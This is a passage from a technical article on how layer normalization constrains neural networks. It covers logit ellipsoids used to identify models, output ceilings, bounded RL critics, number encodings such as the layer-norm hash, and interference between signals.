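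The formula already implies that the logits lie on an ellipsoid. The experiment shows that this constraint holds precisely enough in practice to distinguish two nearly identical models. Epsilon barely loosens the constraint. It shortened the normalized vectors by at most about 0.002% in Llama 3 8B and by up to about 1% in a tiny model with 64 coordinates.

Anyone who has the weights can compute the ellipsoid directly. An outsider has to collect outputs and fit an ellipsoid to them. Carlini and colleagues had described a way to do this, which reduces each output to $d$ coordinates and then fits a quadratic surface to the resulting points. A quadratic surface in $d$ dimensions has $d(d+3)/2$ unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one equation, so a model with 4,096 coordinates requires about 8.4 million outputs. Finlayson and colleagues found that this method sometimes failed on small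 models, because epsilon shifted the points enough that the best-fitting surface was not an ellipsoid. They replaced it with a method that fits only ellipsoids. On the 64-coordinate model, which has 1 million parameters, they closely recovered the ellipsoid's centre, rotation and axes, though epsilon made the estimated axes slightly too short.

For large models, the cost is prohibitive:

| Model | Coordinates | Outputs needed | Cost of the outputs | Projected time to fit |
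|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 | 4 years |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most 4,650 (estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 | not given |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million (hypothetical) | 16,167 years |

The costs are based on OpenAI's prices from September 2025. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolated the times from runs with 8 to 256 coordinates on 64 processors, and offer them only as a rough guide. Fitting time grows with the sixth power of $d$, so doubling the number of coordinates multiplies it by 64. They can't rule out that someone will find a faster way to produce points on an unknown ellipsoid. If nobody does, a provider could share its ellipsoid with a trusted third party, who could then check whether a disputed output came from that provider's model.

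Even a perfect fit leaves the unembedding partly undetermined, because rotating every normalized vector and applying the opposite rotation to the unembedding leaves all the logits the same. Khilar recovered the unembedding of a toy model to machine precision apart from this rotation. When noise was added to the logits, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but Khilar could still find the number of coordinates even under heavy noise.

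### Ceilings in networks that output numbers

The limit matters more when the output is a number, because the right answer may lie beyond it. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Analyzing limits for in-context learning*, trained small transformers to predict the values of polynomials. Each prompt lists pairs of $x$ and $g(x)$ for an unknown polynomial $g$, then gives a new $x$ for which the model must predict $g(x)$. The model's weights don't change while it reads the prompt, so it must infer $g$ from the examples there. The main models had 12 layers and 256 coordinates and saw over 1.3 billion training examples.

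In training, the inputs and the polynomial's coefficients came from the range −1 to 1. In the tests, the inputs stayed in that range, but the coefficients came from the range $-\sigma$ to $\sigma$. For linear functions, the squared error rose from 0.00 at $\sigma = 1$ to 27.85 at $\sigma = 10$. Polynomials of higher degree gave similar results. At degree 6, the error rose from 0.00 to 34.75.

Naim and colleagues found that the predictions had a maximum and a minimum, which they call boundary values. These matched the largest and smallest outputs in the training data. For a linear function $ax+b$ with $a$, $b$ and $x$ all between −1 and 1, the extremes are −2 and 2, but at $\sigma = 10$ the correct answer can be as large as 20.

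To find the cause, they removed parts of the architecture and retrained the models. The ceilings remained when they removed the feed-forward layers but disappeared when they removed layer normalization. The models without layer normalization produced much larger outputs but still failed on functions far outside the training range.

The table shows the squared errors for linear functions. The error of always answering zero comes from a longer preprint with the same title by Naim and Asher (2025). The column for a perfect predictor with a cutoff is a calculated expectation for a predictor that always identifies the right function but replaces answers above 2 with 2 and answers below −2 with −2.

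| $\sigma$ | Always answering zero | Perfect predictor with cutoff (calculated) | Transformer with layer normalization | Transformer without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.000035 | 0.0000097 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 4.14 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 11.56 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 46.92 | 26.0 | 27.85 | 25.44 |

The transformer with layer normalization has about the same average error as the perfect predictor with a cutoff. Its ceilings could therefore account for nearly all of its error, although the matching averages don't prove that it gets everything below them right. The transformer without normalization has no ceiling and can output 20, but at $\sigma = 10$ its error is only 9% lower, so it had still not learned to give the correct large answers.

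Naim and colleagues also raised the ceilings without removing normalization, by training a model on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5, so that the training outputs went up to 30. In the test at $\sigma = 10$, where no correct answer exceeds 20, this model's error was 1.61, compared with 27.85 for the model with the narrow training range. Its error at $\sigma = 1$ was only 0.01, so unfamiliar coefficients still increased the error, but much less than they had for the other model.

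### Why do the ceilings match the training range?

The formula for the limit does not include the training data. With 256 coordinates, $\sqrt d$ is 16, so gain-weighted readout weights with a norm of 0.125 allow an output of 2. Weights ten times as large would allow an output of 20. Training could have produced such weights but evidently did not.

One likely reason is that no training example required an output above 2, so a higher limit would not have reduced the training error. A higher limit may also make predictions less accurate, because it requires larger readout weights, and these amplify the errors in the normalized vector's direction, which is never exactly right. The predictions are then most accurate when the weights are just large enough to cover the training range.

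If that is right, a model trained on a wider range should make proportionally larger errors. The results for linear functions fit this prediction quite well. The table shows results from the test at $\sigma = 1$, and the typical miss is the square root of the squared error.

| Training range | Largest output in training | Squared error | Typical miss | Miss as a share of the largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
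| −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.000035 | 0.006 | 0.3% |
| −5 to 5 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| −10 to 10 | 110 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.3% |
| −100 to 100 | 10,100 | 2,218 | 47 | 0.5% |

Naim and colleagues describe the result for the widest range as a sharp deterioration, which is accurate for a user who needs answers between −2 and 2. But the model's precision hardly changed relative to the range it had to cover. This doesn't show that normalization is responsible for this pattern. Training on squared error makes any model concentrate on the largest outputs, so a model without normalization might show the same pattern.

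Naim and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the ceilings. As the input $x$ grows, the output of the attention layers approaches a linear function of $x$. This output vector and its standard deviation then both grow in proportion to $x$, so their ratio approaches a constant. This explains why the predictions level off for extreme inputs, but not why they level off at the edge of the training range. The argument also doesn't apply to the tests in the tables, where $x$ stayed between −1 and 1 and only the coefficients grew.

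The ablation also doesn't show which normalization sets the ceiling, because the models normalize inside every layer as well as before the readout, and the ablation removed all of these normalizations together. An earlier layer could make the predictions level off well below what the final readout permits. To test this, one could compute $\sqrt d\,\|w\odot g\|$ for a trained model, subtracting the mean of $w\odot g$ before taking the norm and adding the constant $w\cdot b$ afterward, and compare the result with the observed ceiling. If the two agree, the final normalization is the cause, but if the computed limit is much higher, the cause lies earlier in the network.

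Naim and colleagues conclude from these results that the transformer architecture prevents generalization beyond the training distribution. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the models had at most 38 million parameters and Naim and colleagues expect that larger ones may be less severely limited. The model trained on the range −5 to 5 also did fairly well with coefficients twice as large as any it had seen.

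### Ceilings on purpose in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, researchers use the same ceiling deliberately. Many agents rely on a critic, a network that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$, which is the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The critic learns partly from its own estimates, because the target for $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus a slightly discounted estimate of the next action's value. If the critic overestimates an action that is missing from its data, the error raises the target, which raises the next estimate, and the values can grow without limit.

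Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, ran into this problem when they trained agents on a mixture of new experience and old recordings. Putting layer normalization into the critic solved it, and they explained why with a short derivation. Let $\psi$ be the normalized vector inside the critic. The critic sets its negative coordinates to zero, which can only shorten it, and takes a weighted sum with weights $w$. Therefore

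$$|Q(s,a)| = |w\cdot\mathrm{relu}(\psi)| \le \|w\|\,\|\mathrm{relu}(\psi)\| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi\|.$$

Ball and colleagues give the final bound as $\|w\|$, which would be correct if $\psi$ had length 1. With the standard layer normalization formula and a gain of 1, $\psi$ has length $\sqrt d$, so the bound is $\sqrt d\,\|w\|$. The argument still works with this larger constant, because the bound holds for every action, including those that never occur in the data.

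They illustrated the effect by training small networks to predict a point's distance from the origin, using points from a circle of radius 0.5. Outside the circle, the plain network's predictions kept rising, while those of the network with layer normalization stayed bounded. The true distance also keeps rising, so the bounded network must be wrong far enough out. For a critic, this is usually the better kind of error, because an inflated value for an untried action feeds back into training.

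The effect on performance was large in some tasks. In simulations of a robot hand that spins a pen, opens a door or moves a ball, removing layer normalization lowered average performance and made it vary much more between runs. When Ball and colleagues kept only 22 expert demonstrations out of 500 recordings, the agent with layer normalization still outperformed earlier methods, while the agent without it made no progress on any task.

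Later work uses the bound in different ways. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) adopts layer normalization for the reason Ball and colleagues gave. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) uses it without gain or bias and follows it with a final layer that also has no bias, so the size of a value estimate cannot exceed $\sqrt d$ times the norm of its readout weights. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a limit that doesn't depend on the weights. Its critic assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns, and the value estimate is the probability-weighted average of those returns, so it must lie between the smallest and largest return on the list.

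A limit that depends on the weights is weaker, because training changes the weights. It stops the critic from assigning enormous values to untried actions at any given moment, but the values can still climb if $w$ grows. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this limit by training a simulated walking robot with a very wide critic and four training updates per step of experience, a setting in which values often explode. A safeguard stopped any run whose average value exceeded one million or whose training loss exceeded 100 million. It stopped 17 of 32 runs with a plain critic and none of the 32 runs with layer normalization. The normalized critics' values also grew more slowly early in training, but their agents ended up with a lower median reward than the agents with plain critics.

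None of these comparisons isolates the bound, because layer normalization also changes how gradients flow through the critic. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on 26 Atari games, a carefully configured version of batch normalization matched layer normalization over the course of training and finished with a higher score. That version used the statistics of the current mini-batch, which also imposes a limit, since none of $n$ numbers can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from their mean. But this limit applies to each activation across the batch, not to the length of a single example's vector. A network can therefore get good value estimates without fixing that length, even if fixing it is a dependable way to keep them finite.

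## How can a network arrange a vector so that a needed value survives?

A number survives layer normalization only if changing it also changes the vector's direction. Researchers have found several ways to arrange this, mostly in proofs about what transformers can compute. To compare them, suppose a network has computed a value $v$, which is 3 for one input and 6 for another. A later layer should respond differently to the two. We again assume a gain of 1, a bias of 0 and a negligible epsilon.

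### A value and its negative

The simplest arrangement puts $v$ in one coordinate and $-v$ in another. Layer normalization turns both (3, −3) and (6, −6) into (1, −1), and it turns (−3, 3) into (−1, 1), so only the sign of $v$ survives.

A network can keep mean subtraction from changing a vector by pairing every coordinate with its negative. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) uses this arrangement in a hand-built transformer. The coordinates always sum to zero, so layer normalization only divides them. The division is harmless in this transformer because multiplying the activations by a positive number never changes its final decision.

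These mirrored coordinates double the width of the vector. They are unnecessary with RMSNorm, and a large model with layer normalization doesn't need them either, because it can store $v$ along any direction perpendicular to the all-ones vector. The examples below use them because they make the arithmetic easy.

Chiang and Cholak also use the loss of size. Their transformer solves PARITY, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Its output $s$ is positive for odd counts and negative for even ones, but it shrinks as the string gets longer. With 100 tokens and one free constant of the design set to 1, $s$ is about ±0.00015 without normalization, which gives the right answer a probability of 50.004%. They therefore added a layer that sets all but two coordinates to zero, leaving $(s, -s, 0, \dots, 0)$. Layer normalization turns the first coordinate into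 $\sqrt{d/2}$ or $-\sqrt{d/2}$, however small $s$ was, and a large enough weight can then bring the probability of the right answer as close to 1 as desired. This works fully only when epsilon is zero, because with a positive epsilon the probability still falls as the strings get longer.

### A reference component

The pair $(v, -v)$ fails because the scale factor grows in exact proportion to $v$. A constant $c$, with its own mirror, prevents this. The vector $(v, -v, c, -c)$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{(v^2+c^2)/2}$, so its first coordinate after normalization is

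$$\frac{\sqrt2\,v}{\sqrt{v^2+c^2}}.$$

With $c = 4$, this gives 0.849 for $v = 3$ and 1.177 for $v = 6$. The two inputs now produce different outputs, though the second is not twice the first. With $c = 40$, the outputs are 0.106 and 0.210, which are much smaller, but the second is almost twice the first. RMSNorm gives the same results for the two-coordinate vector $(v, c)$.

The constant $c$ is a component of known size that a later layer can use to determine the size of another component. When $v$ is much smaller than $c$, it hardly affects the scale factor, so normalization divides by nearly the same number every time and the output is nearly proportional to $v$. The output falls 1% short of exact proportionality when $v$ is about a seventh of $c$, and 29% short when the two are equal. As $v$ grows further, the output levels off and never reaches $\sqrt2$. It still increases with $v$,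 so in exact arithmetic every value of $v$ can be recovered.

The first coordinate divided by the third is always exactly $v/c$. With $c = 4$, the third coordinate is 1.131 for $v = 3$ and 0.784 for $v = 6$, and the division gives 0.75 and 1.5. A feed-forward layer can only approximate this division, and needs several neurons to do it. A large $c$ makes the division unnecessary. With $c = 40$, multiplying the first coordinate by a single weight of $40/\sqrt2 \approx 28.3$ gives 2.99 for $v = 3$ and 5.93 for $v = 6$.

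That weight also multiplies any error in the coordinate it is applied to. The table shows how far off the recovered $v$ would be if the normalized first coordinate were off by 0.01 and the later layer used only that coordinate.

| Value of $v$ | Error in $v$ with $c = 4$ | Error in $v$ with $c = 40$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.55 |

A small reference is more precise for small values but nearly useless for values well above it, where the output levels off. A large reference covers a wider range of values with less precision. The best reference for telling 3 from 6 is $c = \sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$, which puts their directions 19.5 degrees apart. With $c = 40$, they are only 4.2 degrees apart.

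The earlier layers have almost nothing to compute, since a bias or a fixed part of the token embeddings can supply a constant reference. The rest of the vector is harder to handle because it also affects the scale factor. A steady total size simply adds to the reference, but if that size varies, so does the reading of $v$. Some image generators seem to have learned a reference component of this kind, and researchers have proposed that the very large activations in language models play a similar role.

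### A compensating component

Exact proportionality requires a scale factor that doesn't depend on $v$ at all. A network can achieve this by replacing the constant with a component that shrinks as $v$ grows. Choose a number $R$ at least as large as any value that will occur, and let $u = \sqrt{R^2 - v^2}$. The vector $(v, -v, u, -u)$ then has standard deviation $R/\sqrt2$ for every input, because $v^2 + u^2$ is always $R^2$, and its first coordinate becomes

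$$\frac{\sqrt2\,v}{R}.$$

With $R = 10$, the compensating component is 9.54 for $v = 3$ and 8 for $v = 6$. The outputs are 0.424 and 0.849. Doubling $v$ doubles the output because normalization now multiplies $v$ by a fixed number.

This arrangement fails when $v$ exceeds $R$, because no real $u$ exists. A large $R$ also reduces precision, just as a large reference does. With $R = 40$, an error of 0.01 in the normalized coordinate shifts the recovered $v$ by 0.28, whether $v$ is 3, 6 or 30.

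The earlier layers must also compute a square root, which they can only approximate, because a feed-forward layer that sets negative numbers to zero can only produce functions made of straight pieces. Yang and colleagues show how to build such a function of one variable with $n$ pieces from $n + 1$ neurons. As $v$ runs from 0 to $R$, the exact pair $(v, u)$ moves along a quarter circle, and the approximation replaces this arc with $n$ chords. If the chords are equally long, the approximate pair's length is lowest in the middle of a chord, where it is $R\cos(45°/n)$. Four pieces are therefore enough to keep the length within 1.9% of $R$, and eight pieces keep it within 0.5%.

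The layer that computes $v$ must also produce $u$ from the same inputs, because a layer that reads $v$ after normalization, without any reference, cannot compute the right $u$. If the stream also carries other content of varying size, $u$ has to compensate for that too.

### The layer-norm hash

Some values reach the residual stream multiplied by an unwanted factor, which normalization can remove. An attention head computes averages, so a head that counts how many of the first $i$ tokens meet some condition produces $v/i$ instead of the count $v$. A count of three becomes 0.25 when $i = 12$ and 0.15 when $i = 20$. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) introduced the layer-norm hash to remove the factor of $1/i$.

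A second average supplies what is missing. If a head averages a value that is 1 at the first token and 0 at all the others, it produces $1/i$. The hash of two numbers $x$ and $y$ is the normalized vector $(x, y, -x, -y)$, which depends only on their ratio as long as any common factor is positive. For 12 tokens, the two averages are 0.25 and 0.083. For 20 tokens, they are 0.15 and 0.05. The ratio is 3 both times, so the hashes are identical:

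$$\phi(v/i,\,1/i) = \phi(v, 1) = \frac{(v,\,1,\,-v,\,-1)}{\sqrt{2(v^2+1)}}.$$

Merrill and Sabharwal divide by the norm, so the hash has length 1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it twice as long. The hash of 3 is (0.671, 0.224, −0.671, −0.224), and the hash of 6 is (0.697, 0.116, −0.697, −0.116). The hash uses the reference arrangement with $c = 1$, except that the value and its reference can shrink by the same factor without changing the hash.

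The dot product of two hashes is the cosine of the angle between them, so it equals 1 if the two numbers are equal and is smaller otherwise (0.988 for 3 and 6). An attention head can use hashes as its query and keys to find the token that stores a particular number. Merrill and Sabharwal used this to build transformers that simulate a Turing machine, a standard model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, generating one token per step of the machine. The machine's position on the tape is the sum of its moves so far, which attention can compute only as an average. The hash removes that average's denominator, so the transformer can look up what the machine last wrote at that position. Merrill and Sabharwal note that an older construction stored the position number $i$ itself, which transformers with layer normalization cannot do because $i$ grows without limit.

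Some arithmetic also works directly on hashes. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, turn the hash of $v$ into the hash of $1/v$ by swapping coordinates, and into the hash of $av + b$ by applying a linear map and normalizing again. Doubling the 0.671 in the hash of 3, along with its mirror, and then normalizing gives the hash of 6. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) uses the hash of a ratio to test whether $i$ is a multiple of $m$, by searching for a position $j$ whose hash matches that of $i/m$. One transformer layer is enough to check for equality and detect when no position matches exactly.

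### What the hash requires

The hash depends on normalizing four coordinates by themselves, but a standard transformer normalizes the whole residual stream at once. As Yang and colleagues point out, the other contents of the stream then rescale the hash by a factor that can differ from one position to the next. Even small differences can cause mistakes. When a head's query is the number 3, a token that stores 6 should score 0.988 and the right token 1, but if the factor is 2% larger at the token that stores 6, that token scores 1.008 and outscores the right one.

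Merrill and Sabharwal therefore assume a modified transformer that applies a linear map before each normalization, which can set the irrelevant coordinates to zero. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) makes a similar assumption. Many current models come close to this by applying RMSNorm to queries and keys, after the linear maps that produce them. If such a map picks out only the coordinates of the hash, this second normalization cancels any change in their scale caused by the rest of the stream. However, a model's use of this normalization is not evidence that it computes hashes.

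Distinguishing large numbers also requires high precision. The hashes of 3 and 6 are 9 degrees apart, but those of 99 and 100 are only 0.006 degrees apart, because both vectors point almost straight along the first coordinate and its mirror. The dot product makes the difference even harder to detect, since the cosine of a small angle $\theta$ is about $1 - \theta^2/2$. For 99 and 100, the cosine is only five billionths below 1.

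For whole numbers up to $T$, Li and colleagues guarantee a gap of at least $1/\big(4(T^2+1)^2\big)$ between the dot products of a matching pair and any other pair. The actual smallest gap is about twice that, or roughly $1/(2T^4)$ for large $T$, so doubling $T$ makes the gap about 16 times smaller.

The proofs mostly avoid this problem by using hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score, however small the margin. Softmax spreads the weight across nearly equal scores. Yang and colleagues give a bound that implies a softmax head choosing among 100 positions would have to multiply its scores by about a billion to retrieve a single bit reliably. The proofs also let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input's length, while real models use a fixed number of bits.

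### Numbers as directions

A network can use the available directions more evenly by assigning one to each number. Suppose $v$ is a whole number from 0 to 9. The network can place it on a circle at an angle of $36° \times v$ and store the cosine and sine of that angle, along with their negatives. The number 3 lies at 108 degrees, with coordinates (−0.309, 0.951), and 6 lies at 216 degrees, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588). All ten vectors have the same length, so normalization multiplies each by $\sqrt2$ and leaves the angles between them unchanged.

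The table compares this with the hash, assuming that the computer calculates each dot product exactly and rounds it once to the given format. Two numbers count as distinguishable if the rounded result is below 1.

| Number format | Significant binary digits | Whole numbers the hash can tell apart | Values a circle can tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0 to 4 | 100 |
| float16 | 11 | 0 to 7 | 284 |
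| float32 | 24 | 0 to 64 | about 25,700 |

The hash does worse partly because its reference is 1. If the reference were equal to the largest number, numbers up to about 2,000 would stay distinct in float32. Merrill and Sabharwal could not choose such a reference because they wanted one transformer to work for inputs of any length, which means there is no largest number. A circle also needs a fixed range, since 10 would land on the same point as 0. It also requires the earlier layers to compute a sine and a cosine, which a feed-forward layer can again approximate with straight line segments.

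A network can also turn numbers into directions by giving each range of values its own direction. Suppose three coordinates peak at 0, 5 and 10 respectively, and each falls linearly to zero at the neighboring peaks. The number 3 becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0), and 6 becomes (0, 0.8, 0.2). RMSNorm rescales these vectors but keeps the ratio of 0.4 to 0.6, which shows where 3 lies between 0 and 5. More coordinates give a finer scale, and each needs only a few neurons to compute.

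At the extreme, each value gets its own coordinate, and its vector has a 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The dot product is then 1 for matching values and 0 for different ones, so even coarse rounding does no damage. By the same bound from Yang and colleagues, a softmax head choosing among 100 positions would need to multiply its scores by only about 7. But a million values would take a million coordinates. Vectors that are only nearly perpendicular can take far fewer. By a formula from Yang and colleagues, about 2,800 coordinates are enough for a million values if dot products of up to 0.25 between different values are acceptable. This saves coordinates only when there are many values. For 150 values, the formula gives about 1,100 coordinates, while one coordinate per value takes only 150.

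As a compromise, a network can store the value in binary, where 3 is 011 and 6 is 110. It can represent each 1 as the pair (1, −1) and each 0 as (−1, 1). The vector for every number then has a mean of zero and the same length, and a later layer has to recover only signs, which survive coarse rounding. Ten pairs cover more than a thousand values. This encoding requires more work from the earlier layers, because the last digit changes every time the number increases by one. A single feed-forward layer that computed that digit from $v$ would need about as many neurons as there are values.

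Any arrangement needs enough bits to tell the values apart. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) states that to distinguish $N$ positions, the number of coordinates times the number of bits in each must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of $N$. Distinguishing 150 values takes at least 8 bits in total. The hash relies almost entirely on the bits in a few coordinates, while a separate coordinate for each value relies on the number of coordinates.

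### Do trained networks use these arrangements?

People constructed the arrangements so far by choosing the weights or working out the formulas, which proves that a network could use them but not that training would find them. For the PARITY task, Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer was right on every string they tested, with lengths up to 1,000, yet they could not get an ordinary transformer to learn the task. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise caution that their constructions do not show that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively.

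Evidence that networks can store numbers as directions comes from a trained language model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so to predict a line break it has to track how many characters the current line contains and compare that count with the length of earlier lines.

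Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream separately for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates after the second layer still explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, even though the averages don't lie along a single direction. Ten features, which are directions the researchers extracted with an automated method, also describe the same representation. Each feature is active over its own range of counts. One responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the counts increase. Usually two features are active at a time, and together they mark a position on the curve, much like the coordinates centred on 0, 5 and 10 above.

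Interventions show that the model uses this representation. When Gurnee and colleagues erased the six-dimensional subspace in an early layer, predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also took a prompt that ended 42 characters into a line and, within those six dimensions only, replaced the average vector for 42 with the average for other counts. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

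Building the curve takes several attention heads. Each of the important heads in the first layer writes along nearly a straight line, and the curve appears only in their sum. Five of these heads explain 93% of the variance in the count, and 11 heads from the first two layers explain 97%. The count remains approximate, and classifiers trained to read it after the second layer were typically off by about 5 characters.

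Other models show signs of the same pattern. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the line-breaking setup with openly released models and found features that each respond most strongly at a particular position in the line and more weakly on either side.

Gurnee and colleagues give two main reasons for the curve, and neither depends on normalization. One is that a linear map can rotate a curve. An attention head can compare the character count with the line width by rotating one curve to match the other and taking a dot product, which is largest when the two numbers are equal. Some heads in the model rotate with a small offset, so they respond just before the line is full. If both numbers were sizes along a single direction, the dot product would multiply them, and a count of 60 would always score higher than a count of 50, even when the line width was 50.

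Their other reason is that separating 150 counts along one direction would require some extremely long vectors, whereas a curve in several dimensions can keep the counts far enough apart with vectors of similar length. The number of characters remaining has a smaller range, and the model represents it in fewer dimensions, with two capturing 92% of the variation.

Normalization is mentioned only in parentheses, as something that makes the crowding worse. Points along a straight line can be arbitrarily far apart, but after normalization the line covers at most 180 degrees. The reference component also has a limited range of angles. As $v$ goes from zero to infinity beside a fixed $c$, the vector turns by only 90 degrees, which leaves an average of 0.6 degrees for each of 150 counts.

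Line breaking is therefore good evidence that a trained model stores a number as a direction and relies on it, but weak evidence that normalization is the cause, because a model without normalization would still benefit from being able to rotate its counts. Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the counts but did not change the normalization, so their experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

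## What happens to signals that are all divided by the same number?

The residual stream carries many signals, such as a token's identity and its position in the text. Normalization divides them all by the same scale factor, so a change in one signal changes the normalized size of every other. This coupling can disturb a layer that uses only one of the signals, and it weakens old signals whenever later layers write larger ones. The coupling also makes normalization nonlinear, and a network can use that nonlinearity to compute.

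### Two signals, one scale factor

Suppose RMSNorm receives two coordinates, each holding one signal. If both signals are 5, the root mean square is 5 and the output is (1, 1). If the second signal rises to 12, the root mean square rises to 9.19 and the output is (0.54, 1.31). The first signal's normalized value falls by almost half, although its input value is still 5. The input (2.08, 5) gives the same output, so later layers cannot distinguish a rise in the second signal from a fall in the first.

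Most signals in a large model have much less influence than this. If the signals are perpendicular and one of them supplies a share $s$ of the vector's squared length, doubling that signal multiplies the normalized size of each of the others by $1/\sqrt{1+3s}$. The others shrink by 1.5% if the signal supplies 1% of the squared length, and by 37% if it supplies half.

The shared divisor affects only the sizes of the signals. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proves that a signal that always lies along one direction before layer normalization also lies along a fixed direction afterwards, unless the original direction is the all-ones vector. But the signal's coefficient is divided by the standard deviation of the whole vector. The next weight matrix can therefore pick out the signal the same way every time, but the size of the result depends on everything else in the vector.

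Dividing a vector by one number also preserves the ratios within it. Networks often store more features than they have coordinates, so each feature picks up some interference from the others. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out that RMSNorm scales a feature and this interference by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Rescaling does more harm when a layer compares several vectors, each with its own scale factor, as attention does.

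### When attention needs only one signal

Some attention heads depend on a single signal. For example, many language models contain a circuit of two attention heads that predicts "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text. The first head uses position, not word identity, to find the previous token. It then copies that token's identity, so that the representation of "Potter" records that "Harry" came before it. When "Harry" appears again, the second head searches for a token whose recorded predecessor matches the current word.

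Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, argue that pre-norm makes this separation difficult. Write the residual stream as a sum of signals, $x = a + b + c$, where $a$ stands for a token's position, $b$ for its identity and $c$ for the identity of the token before it. Without normalization, a suitable matrix $P$ extracts $a$ exactly. With RMSNorm, and leaving out the constant $\sqrt d$, the same matrix gives

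$$P\,\frac{x}{\|x\|} = \frac{a}{\|a+b+c\|}.$$

The other two signals are gone from the numerator but still affect the denominator. To remove their influence, the network has to keep the denominator constant. For two signals $a$ and $b$, its square is

$$\|a+b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 + 2\,a\cdot b.$$

If the signals vary independently, a change in one won't reliably cancel a change in another. Menary and colleagues conclude that each signal must have a constant norm and that the signals must lie in perpendicular subspaces. Each signal then moves on its own sphere. Layer normalization also requires all the spheres to be perpendicular to the all-ones vector.

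Some of the arrangements from the previous section meet this condition. The vectors for numbers placed around a circle all have the same length, and so do the vectors for numbers written in binary with a pair of coordinates for each digit. Storing a number as a size along one direction violates the condition unless another component keeps the total length constant.

Putting each signal on its own sphere takes extra coordinates, because fixing a signal's length removes one of its dimensions. Five coordinates can hold one signal on an ordinary sphere, which takes three, and another on a circle, which takes two, but they can't hold two signals on ordinary spheres, which would take six. The overhead is small if the model has few signals with many dimensions each, and large if it has many signals with few dimensions.

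Menary and colleagues also worked out what interference would do to an attention head. A change in the query's length multiplies all of that token's scores by the same number, which makes attention more or less concentrated but doesn't change how the scores rank. Changes in the lengths of the keys can change the ranking, because each key belongs to a different token. Changes in the lengths of the values affect how much the head writes into the stream.

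When one token receives nearly all the attention, small changes in the scores have almost no effect until another token scores higher. Attention then jumps to that token, a change Menary and colleagues call circuit collapse. Suppose a query points in exactly the same direction as the right key. A competing key that is 1% longer scores higher only if it is within about 8 degrees of the right key. If it is 10% longer, it can be as far as 25 degrees away and still score higher.

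### How much interference is there?

To estimate the size of the problem, Menary and colleagues trained small transformers on addition problems. They measured the norms of the vectors that each head read, weighting each vector by the attention it received and excluding the start token. In the pre-norm model, 90% of the norms lay within 20% of the median. They compared this model with one that normalizes the queries, keys and values after the head's matrices extract them. The second model does not require separate spheres, and its norms varied more, as the theory predicts. However, the two models were more alike in one variant of the experiment.

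Next they added random noise to the lengths of the pre-norm model's queries, keys and values. Noise of only 1% in every layer lowered accuracy by about 10% or more. When they added noise to only the queries and keys, most of the damage came from heads that spread their attention over several tokens. Heads that put at least 95% of their attention on one token were stable. The noise had to reach 11% before 1% of these attention patterns switched to a different token. In two other versions of the model, it had to reach 7.5% and 5.5%.

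The noise was artificial and independent for each vector, so the experiment shows how much harm interference of a given size would do, but not whether the model's signals interfere that much. Training adapts a model to whatever interference occurs on familiar inputs, and Menary and colleagues expect problems mainly during training and on unfamiliar inputs.

The comparison between the two models provides no evidence that avoiding interference helps. On familiar problems, the pre-norm model predicted 91.4% of tokens correctly and the alternative 91.0%. On the most complex unfamiliar problems, the pre-norm model scored 66.7% and the alternative 46.8%. Moving the normalization also changes other things, so these results don't rule out interference in the pre-norm model, but interference was evidently not the main obstacle.

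No published study seems to have tested this directly by changing the size of one signal in a trained model and checking whether a head that depends on another signal attends to different tokens. Indirect evidence suggests that the harm is modest. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, normalization lowered the share of grammatical links that probes recovered by only half a percentage point, averaged across the model's layers. But a head could still occasionally attend to the wrong token even if probes work well on average.

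The problem may also be smaller in the many current models that normalize queries and keys again. This second normalization removes the shared factor from the attention scores, but not from the values.

### Why the residual stream grows

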